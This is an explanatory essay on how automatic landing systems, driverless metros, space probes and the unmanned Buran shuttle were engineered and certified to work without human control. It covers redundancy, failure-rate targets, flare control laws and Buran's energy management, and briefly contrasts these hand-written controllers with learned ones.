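# How engineers came to trust fully automatic critical operations before machine learning, and what carries over to learned systems

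## What had to be shown before a machine could work without a human?

Engineers automated critical operations, in which a malfunction can kill people or destroy the vehicle, long before machine learning was widely used. Between the 1940s and 2000, airliners began to land themselves in fog, an empty Soviet space shuttle returned from orbit to a runway, metro trains ran without drivers, and space probes handled faults too far away for anyone on Earth to respond in time. Engineers designed these controllers by hand, as circuits or computer programs, and checked them against a written specification. Many newer controllers learn their behaviour from data. Whether the older reasons for trust apply to them depends on what those reasons were, and they differed considerably between vehicles.

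It was easier to show that an automatic system performed well than to show what would happen after a fault. *Blind Landing*, a late-1950s paper by W. J. Charnley, superintendent of Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit, described an automatic landing system that flew more precisely than pilots did. The system followed a radio beam towards the runway. For the last part it relied on a cable on the ground, whose magnetic field marked the runway's line, and on a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface. But it had only one channel, so nothing could take over if that channel failed. Such a system can outperform pilots on every ordinary landing and still be unfit to carry passengers in fog, because one part breaking at the wrong moment may leave nobody flying the aircraft.

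### Four situations

Much depends on whether the vehicle has a safe state, a condition it can enter after a fault and stay in without harm.

| | Is there a safe state? | Is a human aboard or watching? | Could that human help in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner landing in fog | Not in the air, though it can climb away and try again | Pilots at the controls | Often, but hardly in the last seconds if they cannot see the runway |
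| Buran, the Soviet shuttle, in 1988 | No: it came down as a glider, with one attempt | Nobody aboard; controllers on the ground | Very little |
| Driverless metro train | Yes: stopped, with the brakes on | Passengers aboard; staff in a control room | Usually, since a stopped train can wait |
| Distant space probe | For most of the voyage, but not during a landing or an engine burn that cannot wait | Nobody aboard; operators on Earth | Only if the probe can wait minutes or hours for a command |

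Stopping a train usually gives people time to reach it, so its designers can concentrate on showing that every dangerous fault ends in braking and leave the rest to those who arrive later. The exceptions include a train halted in a smoky tunnel, which is not safe for long. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. It can abandon the landing and climb, a manoeuvre called a go-around, but this burns fuel and the aircraft must still land somewhere. The probe can shut down to a quiet "safe mode" for most of its life, but not during the few minutes when it must brake into orbit around a planet or miss it.

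"Removing the human" also meant different things. In automatic landing, pilots stayed in their seats as monitors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's current rulebook, *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022), counts the displays and controls pilots use for supervision as part of the automatic landing system. It also forbids, in normal conditions, control actions so unusual that a pilot might intervene. This is sensible, since a needless takeover close to the ground is itself dangerous.

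Metro operators gradually moved people from the cab to a control room. Trains on London's Victoria line drove themselves between stations from 1968, but a member of staff stayed at the front. Spacecraft operators gave up very little authority. They planned the mission and could overrule the machine at the next contact, so the spacecraft worked alone only between contacts. The Soviet shuttle Buran came closest to removing the human entirely.

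Aviation rules use an alert height, at least 30 metres and normally no more than 90, to determine how the crew responds to a fault during the approach. Under EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022), a crew that loses one of the required backup systems above the alert height abandons the approach or uses a higher decision height, which is the height by which they must start a go-around unless they can see enough to land. Below the alert height, the crew ignores the same failure and lets the landing continue, which only makes sense if the remaining equipment can complete it.

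### What a fault does to the vehicle

In a fail-safe design, a fault leads to the safe state. For example, a metro train that loses its signal brakes to a halt. Aviation uses the term more broadly. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes fail-safe design to mean assuming that any single part will fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and making sure that no such failure is catastrophic. The narrower railway sense is more useful for comparing vehicles, because an aircraft can meet the FAA's definition without having a safe state.

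A fail-passive design disconnects after a fault without upsetting the vehicle, and a human takes over. For example, if the autopilot disconnects at 40 metres, the aircraft is still steady and on course, and the pilot lands or climbs away. EASA says there is no significant deviation, "but the landing is not completed automatically". Two autopilots that check each other can provide this. If they disagree, the system can tell that one is wrong but not which one, so both have to disconnect.

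A fail-operational design completes the task after any single fault. If one autopilot fails just above the runway, the others continue through touchdown. These systems typically use either three autopilots, so that two remain to check each other after a fault, or two autopilots that each have their own monitor. After the first fault the system is only fail-passive, so fail-operational protection covers only one failure per landing.

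Fail-operational designs depend on redundancy, which means that more than one channel can do the same job. A second altimeter, for example, can take over if the first one breaks. The FAA also requires the channels to be independent. If an applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure. Two altimeters on the same fuse are not independent, because one blown fuse would disable both. Engineers call an event that disables several channels together a common-cause failure.

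Approval did not always require redundancy. *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a history on a pilots' forum, describes the French Caravelle as the only airliner ever approved to land in such low visibility with a single-channel autopilot, and credits this partly to the aircraft's low wing loading and gentle landing attitude. A forum is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible because a fault is less likely to cause harm in a vehicle that tolerates errors.

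### Meeting the specification and fitting the world

Verification shows that a system meets its written specification. For example, a bench test might confirm that an autopilot begins the flare, the nose-up movement that softens the touchdown, at the specified 15 metres. Validation shows that the specification, and the models behind it, fit the real world. It would check whether 15 metres on the altimeter is still right at an airport where the ground drops away just before the runway, making the instrument read too high. A program can pass verification and still wreck the vehicle if the specification contains a wrong number.

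Automatic landing systems are approved using both simulation and test flights. One limit EASA accepts is a chance of about one in a million, per landing, of touching down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway. The limit rises to one in 100,000 when one condition, such as the aircraft's weight, is at its worst value. No manufacturer flies a million test landings, so applicants get the figure from a simulation that varies wind, weight, radio-beam quality and equipment tolerances. They then fly a programme of real landings, typically 100, mainly to check that the simulation matches the aircraft.

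Operating limits are the written conditions (weather, place, working equipment) under which people may use the system. Boeing 747-400 crews, for example, may land automatically in a crosswind of up to 25 knots, or 5 knots with one engine out. Engineers relied heavily on such limits to reduce the range of conditions that validation had to cover. They did not have to show that a train on a closed track could recognise a cyclist, for instance. Automatic landing also depends on conditions on the ground. A taxiing aircraft can reflect the radio beam and disturb it for the next arrival, so airports restrict movements in fog.

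### How to read a failure rate

A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour means one expected failure in a billion hours of flying. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they together fly 3 million hours a year, so one failure is expected about every 330 years. The rate is an average over the whole fleet and its whole life, so it does not mean that any single aircraft will last a billion hours.

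The worse a failure's consequences, the less often the FAA allows it to happen. A failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must occur at a rate on the order of 10⁻⁹ per hour or less. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" failures, such as those that overload the crew so much that it can't be relied on, and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones.

The strictest of these numbers came from division and not from measurement. By the FAA's account, British officials working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard jointly proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

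10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit thus applies to each kind of failure separately. If a hundred kinds of failure were all exactly at the limit, the imaginary fleet described above would have about one catastrophe every three years. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It warns that the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and it does not accept a low calculated probability as sufficient where experience indicates that the failure can occur.

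A rate per landing measures something different from a rate per hour, and converting one to the other requires knowing how long the part is exposed. If a part fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it fails within t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

Suppose an autopilot fails on average once in 1,000 hours, so that λ is 10⁻³ per hour. If a check shows it working 36 seconds (0.01 hours) before touchdown, the chance that it fails in the time left is about 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. If it is a backup that nobody has checked for 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed is almost 10%. The risk on that landing is nearly ten thousand times higher, even though the part and its hourly failure rate are the same.

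Averaging risk over a whole flight can also hide a danger that exists only during landing. If a landing system has a 10⁻⁸ chance of catastrophic failure on each ten-hour flight, the average is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which seems to meet the limit, but every passenger still faces the full 10⁻⁸ risk at landing. For a failure that matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA requires applicants to divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, so this system would not meet the limit. EASA similarly bars applicants from reducing the calculated risk on the grounds that crews make only a few of their landings automatically.

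These rates also give a rough measure of how much human help matters. Under EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), a fail-passive system may lose automatic control below the decision height as often as once in a thousand approaches, since the pilot can still land or climb away. For a fail-operational system, total loss below the alert height must be "extremely remote", which on the FAA's scale means 10⁻⁷ or less. The comparison is inexact because the two heights differ, but it suggests that having a pilot who can step in raises the permitted failure rate by something like a factor of ten thousand. Designers who could not count on that pilot had to achieve the extra reliability by other means.

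### Written and learned controllers

Engineers write a controller to a specification by deciding what the machine should do in each condition (begin the flare at this height, brake if this signal disappears) and turning those decisions into circuits or code. A reviewer can then trace a behaviour back to its requirement. Engineers wrote even the more unusual controllers of the period this way. The trains on the subway in Sendai, Japan, which opened in 1987, followed rules that people had written in fuzzy logic, a method that handles graded terms such as "slightly too fast".

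A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. To build a learned runway detector, engineers might collect many thousands of camera images, mark the runway in each, and run a procedure that adjusts many numbers until the program's answers match the marks. They can still specify the result, for instance that the program must locate the runway's edge to within a metre, but they do not write the steps that lead from image to answer, so they have no such steps to review. The marked images take the place of a written description of everything that counts as a runway.

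Failure rates are especially hard to apply to learned systems. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. It classes mistakes in requirements or design as errors, and relies on disciplined development to find and correct them. When a learned detector misses a runway in low sunlight, its hardware is still working, and an identical backup given the same image will miss the runway too. Ordinary software can also contain design errors, so the difference is partly one of degree, but an engineer who finds one there can usually point to the faulty line and correct it.

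### Timeline, 1945 to 1999

- 1945–46: Britain set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit. Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, described its work as a long-term attack on bad-weather landing, with automatic landing as the next major step.
- March 1964: A Hawker Siddeley Trident, a British three-engined airliner, made its first fully automatic landing, on a test flight at Bedford.
- 10 June 1965: Eighty passengers landed at Heathrow in a Trident whose autopilot performed the flare while the pilots steered. The trade-journal notice *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965) called them the first to experience this in scheduled service, a week after the Air Registration Board had approved it.
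- 1967 or 1968: The Caravelle became the first airliner to win approval for automatic landing in very low visibility. *The first autoland in commercial service?* gives March 1967; other accounts give December 1968.
- 1968: The Victoria line opened in London with automatic driving and staff in the cab.
- 1972: The Trident won approval for landing in very low visibility, which British regulators extended to still worse conditions in 1975.
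- 1977: NASA launched the two Voyager probes towards the outer planets.
- 1981: The Port Island Line in Kobe, Japan, opened without drivers.
- 1982: The FAA first attached numerical probabilities to its safety categories.
- 1983: Lille, in northern France, opened Europe's first driverless metro.
- 15 November 1988: Buran orbited the Earth and landed with nobody aboard.
- 1998: Paris opened Line 14 of its metro, the city's first line built for driverless trains.
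- May 1999: NASA's Remote Agent software planned and carried out activities aboard the probe Deep Space 1.

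## How did airliners come to land themselves in fog?

In the 1920s, airmen at Farnborough in England experimented with landing through fog. They took bearings on a balloon moored above the fog, or watched for smoke shells fired from the ground at set intervals. The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* quotes F. W. Meredith, who told the Royal Aeronautical Society in 1930 that air transport in fog was practicable but involved "an element of risk".

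By 1945 radio had solved much of the problem of finding the runway. According to Taylor, a skilful pilot following the American SCS 51 radio beam could descend to 60 or 75 metres, about 1,100 metres short of touchdown, but then had to see the ground to land. Britain's new Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) worked on this final stage. One option was to show the pilot an artificial picture of the runway. Taylor thought this might be impossible, because it needed radio waves short enough for an antenna of reasonable size and long enough to pass through any weather. The other option was to automate the steering. A pilot landing on instruments combines signals from gyroscopes and radio receivers and moves the controls accordingly. Taylor thought it a logical step to give this task to a machine, but left open whether a "black box" following fixed laws could replace the pilot.

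The autopilots of the time were not good enough. They held aircraft level at cruising speed, but control surfaces lose effect as an aircraft slows, so an autopilot must move them further to correct the same error. The first one BLEU tried applied at most about one degree of aileron for each degree of roll, which was too little. Its replacement, made by the British firm Smiths, responded more strongly, but its reference for "wings level" could become inaccurate during a long turn, such as one flown while waiting to land. After engineers corrected this, the aircraft still averaged 19 metres from the runway's centre line over a hundred recorded approaches. That was accurate enough for an approach, but not for landing on a typical runway, which is 45 metres wide.

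BLEU therefore added the magnetic cable and the radio altimeter for the final stage. It demonstrated the whole system on a small transport aircraft in July 1950. Progress was slow until 1954, when the Royal Air Force asked for automatic landing on its nuclear bombers. By October 1958 BLEU had made more than 2,000 automatic landings.

### A landing, step by step

The aircraft begins by following the instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams developed from SCS 51. The localiser beam marks the runway's centre line, and the glide slope marks a descent path of about three degrees. Each transmitter sends two overlapping signals with different tones. If the receiver picks up both tones equally, the aircraft is on the line. If one is stronger, the autopilot steers away from the stronger tone. An automatic throttle holds the speed.

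*Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* (McManus, 1970) describes the final descent under BLEU's system. McManus worked for Hawker Siddeley, which built the Trident. Somewhere between 100 and 150 feet (30 to 45 metres), the autopilot stopped following the glide slope, which becomes unreliable near the ground, and briefly held the aircraft's nose at a constant angle. At about 50 feet (15 metres), it began the flare, using the radio altimeter, while the throttles closed at a steady rate.

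In a crosswind an aircraft points slightly into the wind to stay over the centre line. Just before touchdown the autopilot uses the rudder to line the wheels up with the runway, a manoeuvre called decrabbing. If it does this too early, the wind carries the aircraft sideways, and if it does it too late, the tyres meet the runway at an angle.

BLEU had planned to use the magnetic cable for this last stretch of sideways guidance, but cables were awkward to install and many airports had no room for them. As the localiser improved, engineers found that it was accurate enough by itself. Charnley had counted the ability to replace one source of guidance without redesigning the rest among the system's advantages.

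After touchdown the aircraft is still moving at well over 200 kilometres per hour. In moderate fog the pilot can steer by the runway lights. For thicker fog, the FAA circular *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima* calls for a roll-out system, which either steers the aircraft or gives the pilot instrument guidance until the pilot can steer by sight.

### The flare law

BLEU's rule for the flare made the aircraft's sink rate proportional to its height. If h is the height of the wheels above the runway,

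sink rate = h/T,

where T is a time in seconds. A larger T gives a longer and gentler flare. BLEU's recordings of ordinary landings showed that pilots followed a similar curve by eye, with T around 1.5 seconds. With the radio altimeter, Taylor reported, about 4.5 seconds worked best. The system McManus described kept the sink rate to a fifth of the height, so T was 5 seconds.

Taken literally, this rule never brings the aircraft down, because the sink rate approaches zero along with the height. An aircraft that started at 15 metres, sinking at 3.7 metres per second, would still be 10 centimetres up after 20 seconds and 1.4 kilometres. A small constant, b, solves this by aiming the curve slightly below the runway:

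sink rate = (h + b)/T.

Two conditions fix T and b: the sink rate must not jump when the flare begins, and it must have the right value at touchdown. Suppose an aircraft approaches at 70 metres per second on a three-degree slope, so that it sinks at 70 × sin 3°, or 3.66 metres per second. It starts the flare at 15 metres and should touch down at 0.6 metres per second, which is the figure of about two feet per second that Taylor considered safe. Then

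(15 + b)/T = 3.66 at the start, and

b/T = 0.6 at touchdown.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 15/T = 3.06, so T is about 4.9 seconds and b about 2.9 metres. Because the sink rate is the rate at which h falls, h + b decays exponentially:

h + b = (15 + b) × e^(−t/T).

The sink rate decays in the same proportion, from 3.66 to 0.6 metres per second, which takes

t = T × ln(3.66/0.6) ≈ 4.9 × 1.81 ≈ 8.9 seconds.

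At a constant speed, the aircraft would cover about 620 metres in that time. Without a flare, it would hit the ground after 290 metres.

The formula also shows how altimeter errors affect the landing. If the altimeter reads one metre too high, the aircraft touches down about 0.2 metres per second faster. If it reads 2.9 metres too low, the error cancels b and the aircraft floats along the runway. Uneven ground before the runway also makes altimeter readings misleading. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) lists features found at real airports, including a six-metre sea wall just short of the runway and a hillside rising at 12.5%. Over that hillside, the aircraft in the example would sink at 3.7 metres per second while its altimeter showed the height falling at more than 12 metres per second. Taylor called ground contours a major difficulty in 1945, and manufacturers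 must still examine their effect.

### How low, and in what visibility

Regulators divide low-visibility landings into categories by decision height and runway visual range, which is roughly how far along the runway a pilot can see its lights or markings. In the table, the Category II definition is the international one quoted in *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft* (Saul and Wilson, 1963), and the other definitions are from the FAA.

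| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| II | Below 60 m, down to 30 m | Below 800 m, down to 400 m |
| IIIa | Below 30 m, or none | At least 200 m |
| IIIb | Below 15 m, or none | Less than 200 m, down to 50 m |
| IIIc | None | No limit |

In Category IIIc a pilot cannot see well enough even to taxi, so landing safely would leave the aircraft stranded on the runway.

At the decision height, the pilot must abandon the landing unless they can see enough to continue. The alert height is based on the equipment, and a crew that loses a backup system below it carries on with the landing. A crew with a fail-operational system may have an alert height but no decision height, in which case they can touch down without first seeing the runway.

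The American circular set the alert height at 100 feet (30 metres) or less, while Europe's current rules allow up to 90 metres. A higher alert height requires more confidence in the equipment, because after a fault the crew must rely on the remaining channels for longer. On the approach worked out above, an aircraft takes about 13 seconds to reach the runway from 30 metres and about 29 seconds from 90.

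### Triplex and dual-dual autopilots

BLEU's landings had shown that a single autopilot could land an aircraft. Airlines needed a system that could still do so after a fault, and British industry developed two designs.

Smiths built the Trident's automatic landing system. McKinlay (1963), an engineering manager at the firm, described its "triplex" design in *The Flight Development of a Production Automatic Landing System*. Three channels each drove their own electric motor, and all three motors moved the same control. Any one motor was strong enough to fly the aircraft. If a fault made one motor push hard in the wrong direction, the other two resisted it until the strain reached a set force and a switch released the faulty motor's clutch. The other two then carried on, and no separate device was needed to identify the faulty channel.

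Only the pitch and roll controls had three channels. The rudder had two, because Smiths judged that losing automatic rudder control was unlikely to endanger the aircraft as long as the rudder was not left deflected. The automatic throttle was not built to keep working after a fault, since a pilot can control the speed by hand, but it would cut out if a fault drove the throttles hard in one direction. Smiths made these choices by considering each fault in turn, and warned that adding redundancy without first studying the whole system could make it needlessly complicated.

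The Vickers VC10, a long-range airliner, had two autopilots, each with its own monitor, a design now often called dual-dual. If a monitor detected a fault, its autopilot disconnected and the other took over. This only works if the monitors are reliable. Howard (1963), whose company, Elliott, built the system, described the precautions in *The Practical Design and Testing of the Automatic Monitoring System in the VC 10*. For most functions, a second computer with its own sensors repeated the autopilot's calculation, and a comparator disconnected the autopilot if the two results differed too much.

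Howard preferred comparison partly because it made the system easier to analyse. It had become practically impossible to trace the effect of every possible failure in every part. With two separate computers checking each other, engineers could ignore most internal details and focus on places where one fault might affect both. They gave the two sides separate connectors and power supplies, put an insulating barrier between their cables, and fed them from different air-pressure probes so that ice or an insect could not block both.

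The comparator could also fail, so Elliott's engineers designed it with an amplifier that oscillated while the two signals agreed. The oscillation held a pair of relays closed. If the signals disagreed, the oscillation stopped and the relays opened, which disconnected the autopilot. A broken wire or failed component inside the comparator had the same effect.

But small differences between healthy computers could also cause a disconnection. Howard thought one such disconnection every 50 hours would be safe enough, since the second autopilot would take over, but that crews would not trust such a system. Elliott aimed for no more than one per 1,000 hours in each monitored section.

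Duplicating the autopilots would have achieved little if they shared a generator. For a Comet airliner used in trials, Smiths specified three electrical systems, with no connection through which a fault in one could affect the others. The safety gained from such arrangements depends on how often one cause disables several channels, which a later section examines.

### One fatal accident in ten million landings

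Designers needed to know when a landing system was safe enough. The British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) was then developing the One-Eleven, a short-haul jet. In *The BAC One-Eleven and All Weather Landing* (1963), its engineers Webber and Page gave a target of at most a one in ten million risk of a fatal accident each time the landing system was used. They attributed the same number, 10⁻⁷ for the critical phase of approach and landing, to the Air Registration Board, Britain's regulator. If 250 aircraft each made 40,000 automatic landings, a system that just met the target would cause about one fatal accident over the fleet's life.

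Webber and Page gave the principle behind the number but no derivation. Airlines could not introduce landings in worse weather if safety might suffer, so the new system had to be demonstrably as safe as existing low-visibility landings, and preferably safer. The number probably emerged from talks between industry and the regulator. In March 1960, Howard and another Elliott engineer had sent one of the Board's committees a paper on reliability requirements for automatic landing.

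The 10⁻⁷ limit per flight hour for all of an aircraft's systems came later than the automatic landing target and measures something else, so the calculation behind it doesn't explain the target. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, credits automatic landing with bringing numerical safety targets into aviation in the early 1960s, before Concorde accelerated the process. Vincent derives the hourly limit from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, whereas the American account starts from one per million in the 1960s. Both arrive at 10⁻⁷, Vincent's by rounding down to allow for an improvement, so the figure looks more like a sensible round number than a direct result of the statistics.

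A standard of 10⁻⁷ per landing is equivalent to 10⁻⁷ per hour on one-hour flights, but ten times stricter per hour on ten-hour flights. Webber and Page noted that a short-haul aircraft makes more landings in its life and so might need an even stricter standard per landing.

They also accepted that nobody could use experience to show that the system met the target before it entered service. They proposed to show this by analysing faults, then to begin in good weather and lower the weather limits as experience accumulated. McKinlay estimated that 25 to 50 aircraft flying for two years would provide enough data to check the assumed equipment failure rates. If each aircraft made 2,000 landings a year, the total would be 100,000 to 200,000, enough to estimate how often a channel fails but far too few to measure an accident rate of one in ten million.

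### The Trident, from fair weather to fog

British European Airways (BEA) decided in late 1958 that its Tridents should eventually land in all weather. After test landings in 1964, regulators first approved only the automatic flare, while pilots still steered left and right.

The passenger landing of 10 June 1965 took place in fair weather. Later accounts, including those of the FAST Museum and 50SKYSHADES's *Why there was more to the HS Trident*, describe it as fully automatic. *Ear‐to‐ground*, a notice printed that summer, called it an "Autoflare" landing and named a duplex system, which has two channels rather than three. The accounts also differ on whether there were 10 or 80 passengers. The figure of 80 comes from the notice, which is better evidence because it appeared within weeks of the landing.

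The museum also dates the first truly blind landing in scheduled passenger service to 4 November 1966. *Trident autoland*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, gives the same date for a Trident's landing at Heathrow in Category IIIb conditions. Regulators did not approve the Trident for such fog until 1975, so the landing was more likely a trial than a routine passenger flight.

According to the same forum, the Trident received full Category II approval for automatic landing on 7 February 1968, and approval with three channels that September. Airlines took longer to use these approvals. In January 1969 a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1969) that the state airlines expected clearance that year to land in a visual range of 500 metres, although Category II goes down to 400. He expected Heathrow, Gatwick and Liverpool to have suitable ground equipment by then, and other airports to follow.

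*The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings*, an article from February 1971, reports that BEA's fleet was at the Category II limits. The captain had to see the runway from at least 100 feet to monitor the rest of the landing. The article also describes BEA's use of flight recorders to gather evidence for Category III. McKinlay had suggested recorders for this purpose eight years earlier.

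Approval for Category IIIa came in May 1972 and for IIIb in 1975. The 1972 date comes from forum posts that may share a source. 50SKYSHADES independently gives the 1975 date, along with limits of 12 feet for decision height and 75 metres for visual range. In the flare calculated earlier, an aircraft at 12 feet is about four seconds from touchdown, and at 70 metres per second it covers 75 metres in about one second. A pilot might notice that the aircraft was over grass but could hardly judge a landing by eye, so the decision height had become a last check on the automatic system.

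France followed similar steps with the Caravelle. Under its early approval, pilots had to take over at 50 feet on passenger flights and could use the automatic flare only on training flights, according to *The first autoland in commercial service?*. By early 1967, when by one account it won Category III approval, the Caravelle had made 10,000 automatic approaches, 3,500 of which ended in an automatic touchdown.

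Fog still disrupted flights after these approvals. In the discussion *Tridents and the Autoland system*, a researcher of Manchester's air traffic reported finding many Tridents that diverted from London because of fog in the 1970s. One reply suggested that visibility was below the limits then in force. An unequipped airport or an untrained crew would also have forced a diversion. Even so, Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980.

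### What a manufacturer must show today

European rules set limits on where and how an aircraft may touch down, and on how often a landing may exceed them. EASA accepts these probabilities per landing:

| What must not happen | On average | With one condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touching down less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touching down too far along | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
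| An outer wheel more than 21 m from the centre line | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Exceeding the structure's limit load | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| A wing tip, engine or propeller touching the ground first | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The sideways limit assumes a runway 45 metres wide, so a wheel at the limit is 1.5 metres from the edge. The first two limits leave 763 metres of runway for touchdown. If touchdown points followed a normal distribution centred on that stretch, their standard deviation could be no more than about 80 metres for the probability of landing beyond each end to stay within 10⁻⁶. An aircraft at 70 metres per second covers 80 metres in just over a second.

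The limits in the last column rule out a system that lands badly in a strong tailwind but does well on average because it rarely meets one. For wind, EASA adjusts the allowed probability according to how often such winds occur.

Applicants fly about a hundred test landings to check their simulation. These landings reveal little directly about events this rare, so the simulation's result depends on whether its winds, beams and equipment resemble the real ones. EASA therefore wants test flights to reach the full wind limit used in the simulation. If the wind is never strong enough during testing, EASA may accept four or more landings in winds of at least 80% of the limit, if they show comfortable margins and match the simulation. Pilots also make deliberate errors, such as approaching 10 knots too fast.

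EASA lets applicants use simulation to extend flight test results to higher airports, but the permitted extension shrinks as elevation increases. An applicant who has flown test landings at an elevation of 5,000 feet may use simulation to seek approval up to 8,000 feet. After tests at 9,000 feet, the limit is 10,000, and at 11,000 feet or above EASA gives no credit for simulation.

The FAA's older circular relied on the same combination of analysis, simulation and flight tests. For unusual arrangements, it also called for "proof of concept" testing, which covers the crew's response to failures and uses realistic weather and airport facilities. This testing matters most when the safety of the landing depends on a pilot taking over.

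### Could a cheaper system do?

Fail-operational equipment was expensive, particularly for small aircraft. Webber and Page estimated that an all-weather landing system might add 3 or 4% to the price of a long-range jet and up to 9 or 10% to the price of a short-haul one. The VC10 made some 3,500 automatic landings before its operator cut them back in 1974 for economic reasons.

A fail-passive system costs less because it only has to disconnect safely and let the pilot take over. Saul and Wilson described a DC-9 system built on this idea, although for Category II. It had one monitored autopilot, with the two pilots' instruments as the backup. Brown and Gurney, of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Bedford, later reopened the question for thicker fog in *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*. They observed that the accepted requirement for fail-operational systems below 400 metres' visibility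 was already nearly a decade old.

The argument for fail-passive systems is that a failure in the last few seconds is unlikely. If an autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that it fails during the 8.9 seconds of the flare is about 2.5 in a million. To keep the risk below one in ten million, pilots would have to take over safely in about 24 of 25 failures. That sounds easy for a trained pilot, and the airline saves the cost of a second or third channel.

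But the calculation assumes that the pilot can see. With a visual range of 200 metres, an aircraft at 70 metres per second reaches the furthest visible point in under three seconds. Webber and Page reported experiments suggesting that pilots could not safely switch entirely from instruments to sight with cloud at 100 feet and visibility of about 370 metres. They thought a pilot could take over just the steering if the automatics kept control of pitch and speed, but a fail-passive system hands back everything at once when it disconnects.

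The FAA allowed fail-passive systems only in Category IIIa, with a decision height of 50 feet. By that height the pilot must see enough to confirm that the aircraft can land in the right place, and must go around if that view disappears. This did not suit every aircraft, because in a large one the pilot's eyes are far above the wheels and the nose may hide the nearest part of the runway. The compromise seems reasonable because it lets airlines buy the cheaper system for landings where the pilot can see some of the runway, while still requiring equipment that can complete the landing after a failure when visibility is 75 metres.

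### Emergency autoland

Light aircraft have since gained automatic landing too, but for emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly. In 2020 the FAA approved Autoland, a system made by the American electronics company Garmin. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It selects a suitable airport, broadcasts the planned landing by radio, lands using satellite navigation, then brakes and shuts down the engine.

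Reliability matters less for an emergency automatic landing system than for an airliner's routine one, because the emergency system is rarely used and the alternative is usually a crash. If pilots became incapacitated on one flight in a million and the system failed one time in a thousand, both would happen on one flight in a billion. A failure rate of one in a thousand would be intolerable for an airline that used automatic landing every foggy morning.

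The system was first used from start to finish in a real emergency in December 2025, when a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air landed itself near Denver after losing cabin pressure. According to the aircraft's operator, the two pilots aboard had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but chose to leave the system in control.

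## How did Buran land with nobody on board?

The Soviet shuttle Buran returned from orbit as a glider, so it had only one attempt at landing. On 15 November 1988, after two orbits of the Earth, it landed successfully with nobody aboard, in a strong, gusty wind and under cloud 550 metres above the ground.

Soviet officials wanted a shuttle that could fly as an unmanned cargo ship and that ground controllers could bring home if an accident disabled the crew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Space Shuttle Makes Maiden Flight*, Buran's designers considered the automatic landing the crucial test. Most of the technical accounts come from people who worked on the project and had little reason to dwell on what went wrong. Outsiders could check few of the detailed figures in these accounts.

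### Losing energy at the right rate

A pilot with engines can correct a low approach by adding thrust. A glider has only the energy it brought with it, which engineers often express as a height:

E = h + v²/2g,

where h is the actual height, v is the speed and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. With too little energy the ship lands short of the runway, and with too much it overshoots. The table applies the formula to speeds given by a historian of the programme, Lukashevich (2018), in *«БУРАН»*, and by the leader of its atmospheric test flights, Mikoyan, in *BURAN Orbiter Horizontal Flight Tests*.

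| Point in the descent | Height | Speed | Energy as a height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the atmosphere | 100 km | 27,330 km/h | About 3,000 km |
| Start of the manoeuvres near the runway | 20 km | 1,870 km/h | About 34 km |
| Start of the final approach | 4 km | About 630 km/h | About 5.6 km |
| Touchdown | 0 | About 300 km/h | About 0.35 km |

The ship therefore had to lose about 99% of its energy before it came down to 20 kilometres, and to do so at a rate that brought it to Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, and not somewhere else. Kirpischikov, in *Trajectories of BURAN Orbiter’s Descent and Landing*, explains how. The onboard program repeatedly predicted how far the ship would travel and compared this with the distance left. If a(v) is the planned deceleration at speed v, the distance covered while slowing from v₁ to v₂ is

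distance = ∫ v/a(v) dv, taken from v₂ to v₁.

A ship slowing from 27,330 to 1,870 km/h at a constant 3.5 metres per second squared would travel about 8,200 kilometres. If the deceleration were 5% weaker, it would overshoot by more than 400 kilometres. Buran's planned deceleration varied with speed, and the engineers described it with polynomials so that the computer could get the distance from a formula without a long calculation. When the predicted distance was wrong, the program adjusted the plan.

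Buran controlled its deceleration by banking. Banking tilts the wings' lift sideways, so the ship sinks faster into thicker air, where drag is greater. The program switched the bank from side to side to keep the ship heading for the runway. Hot ionised gas around the ship blocked radio contact for 18 minutes during this phase, so nobody on the ground could have corrected its course.

### From 20 kilometres to the runway

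Near the runway, the ship used up its remaining surplus energy by flying a longer path. It flew part of the way around one of the imaginary vertical cylinders that engineers had placed beside the approach, then lined up with the runway. At 20 kilometres, the program assembled as many as four possible paths from spirals, straight lines and arcs. It compared the energy each path needed with the energy the ship had, and chose one for which the difference was acceptably small. If even the best path was too short, the ship first turned away to lose more energy. The program also recalculated the path if the ship strayed too far from it.

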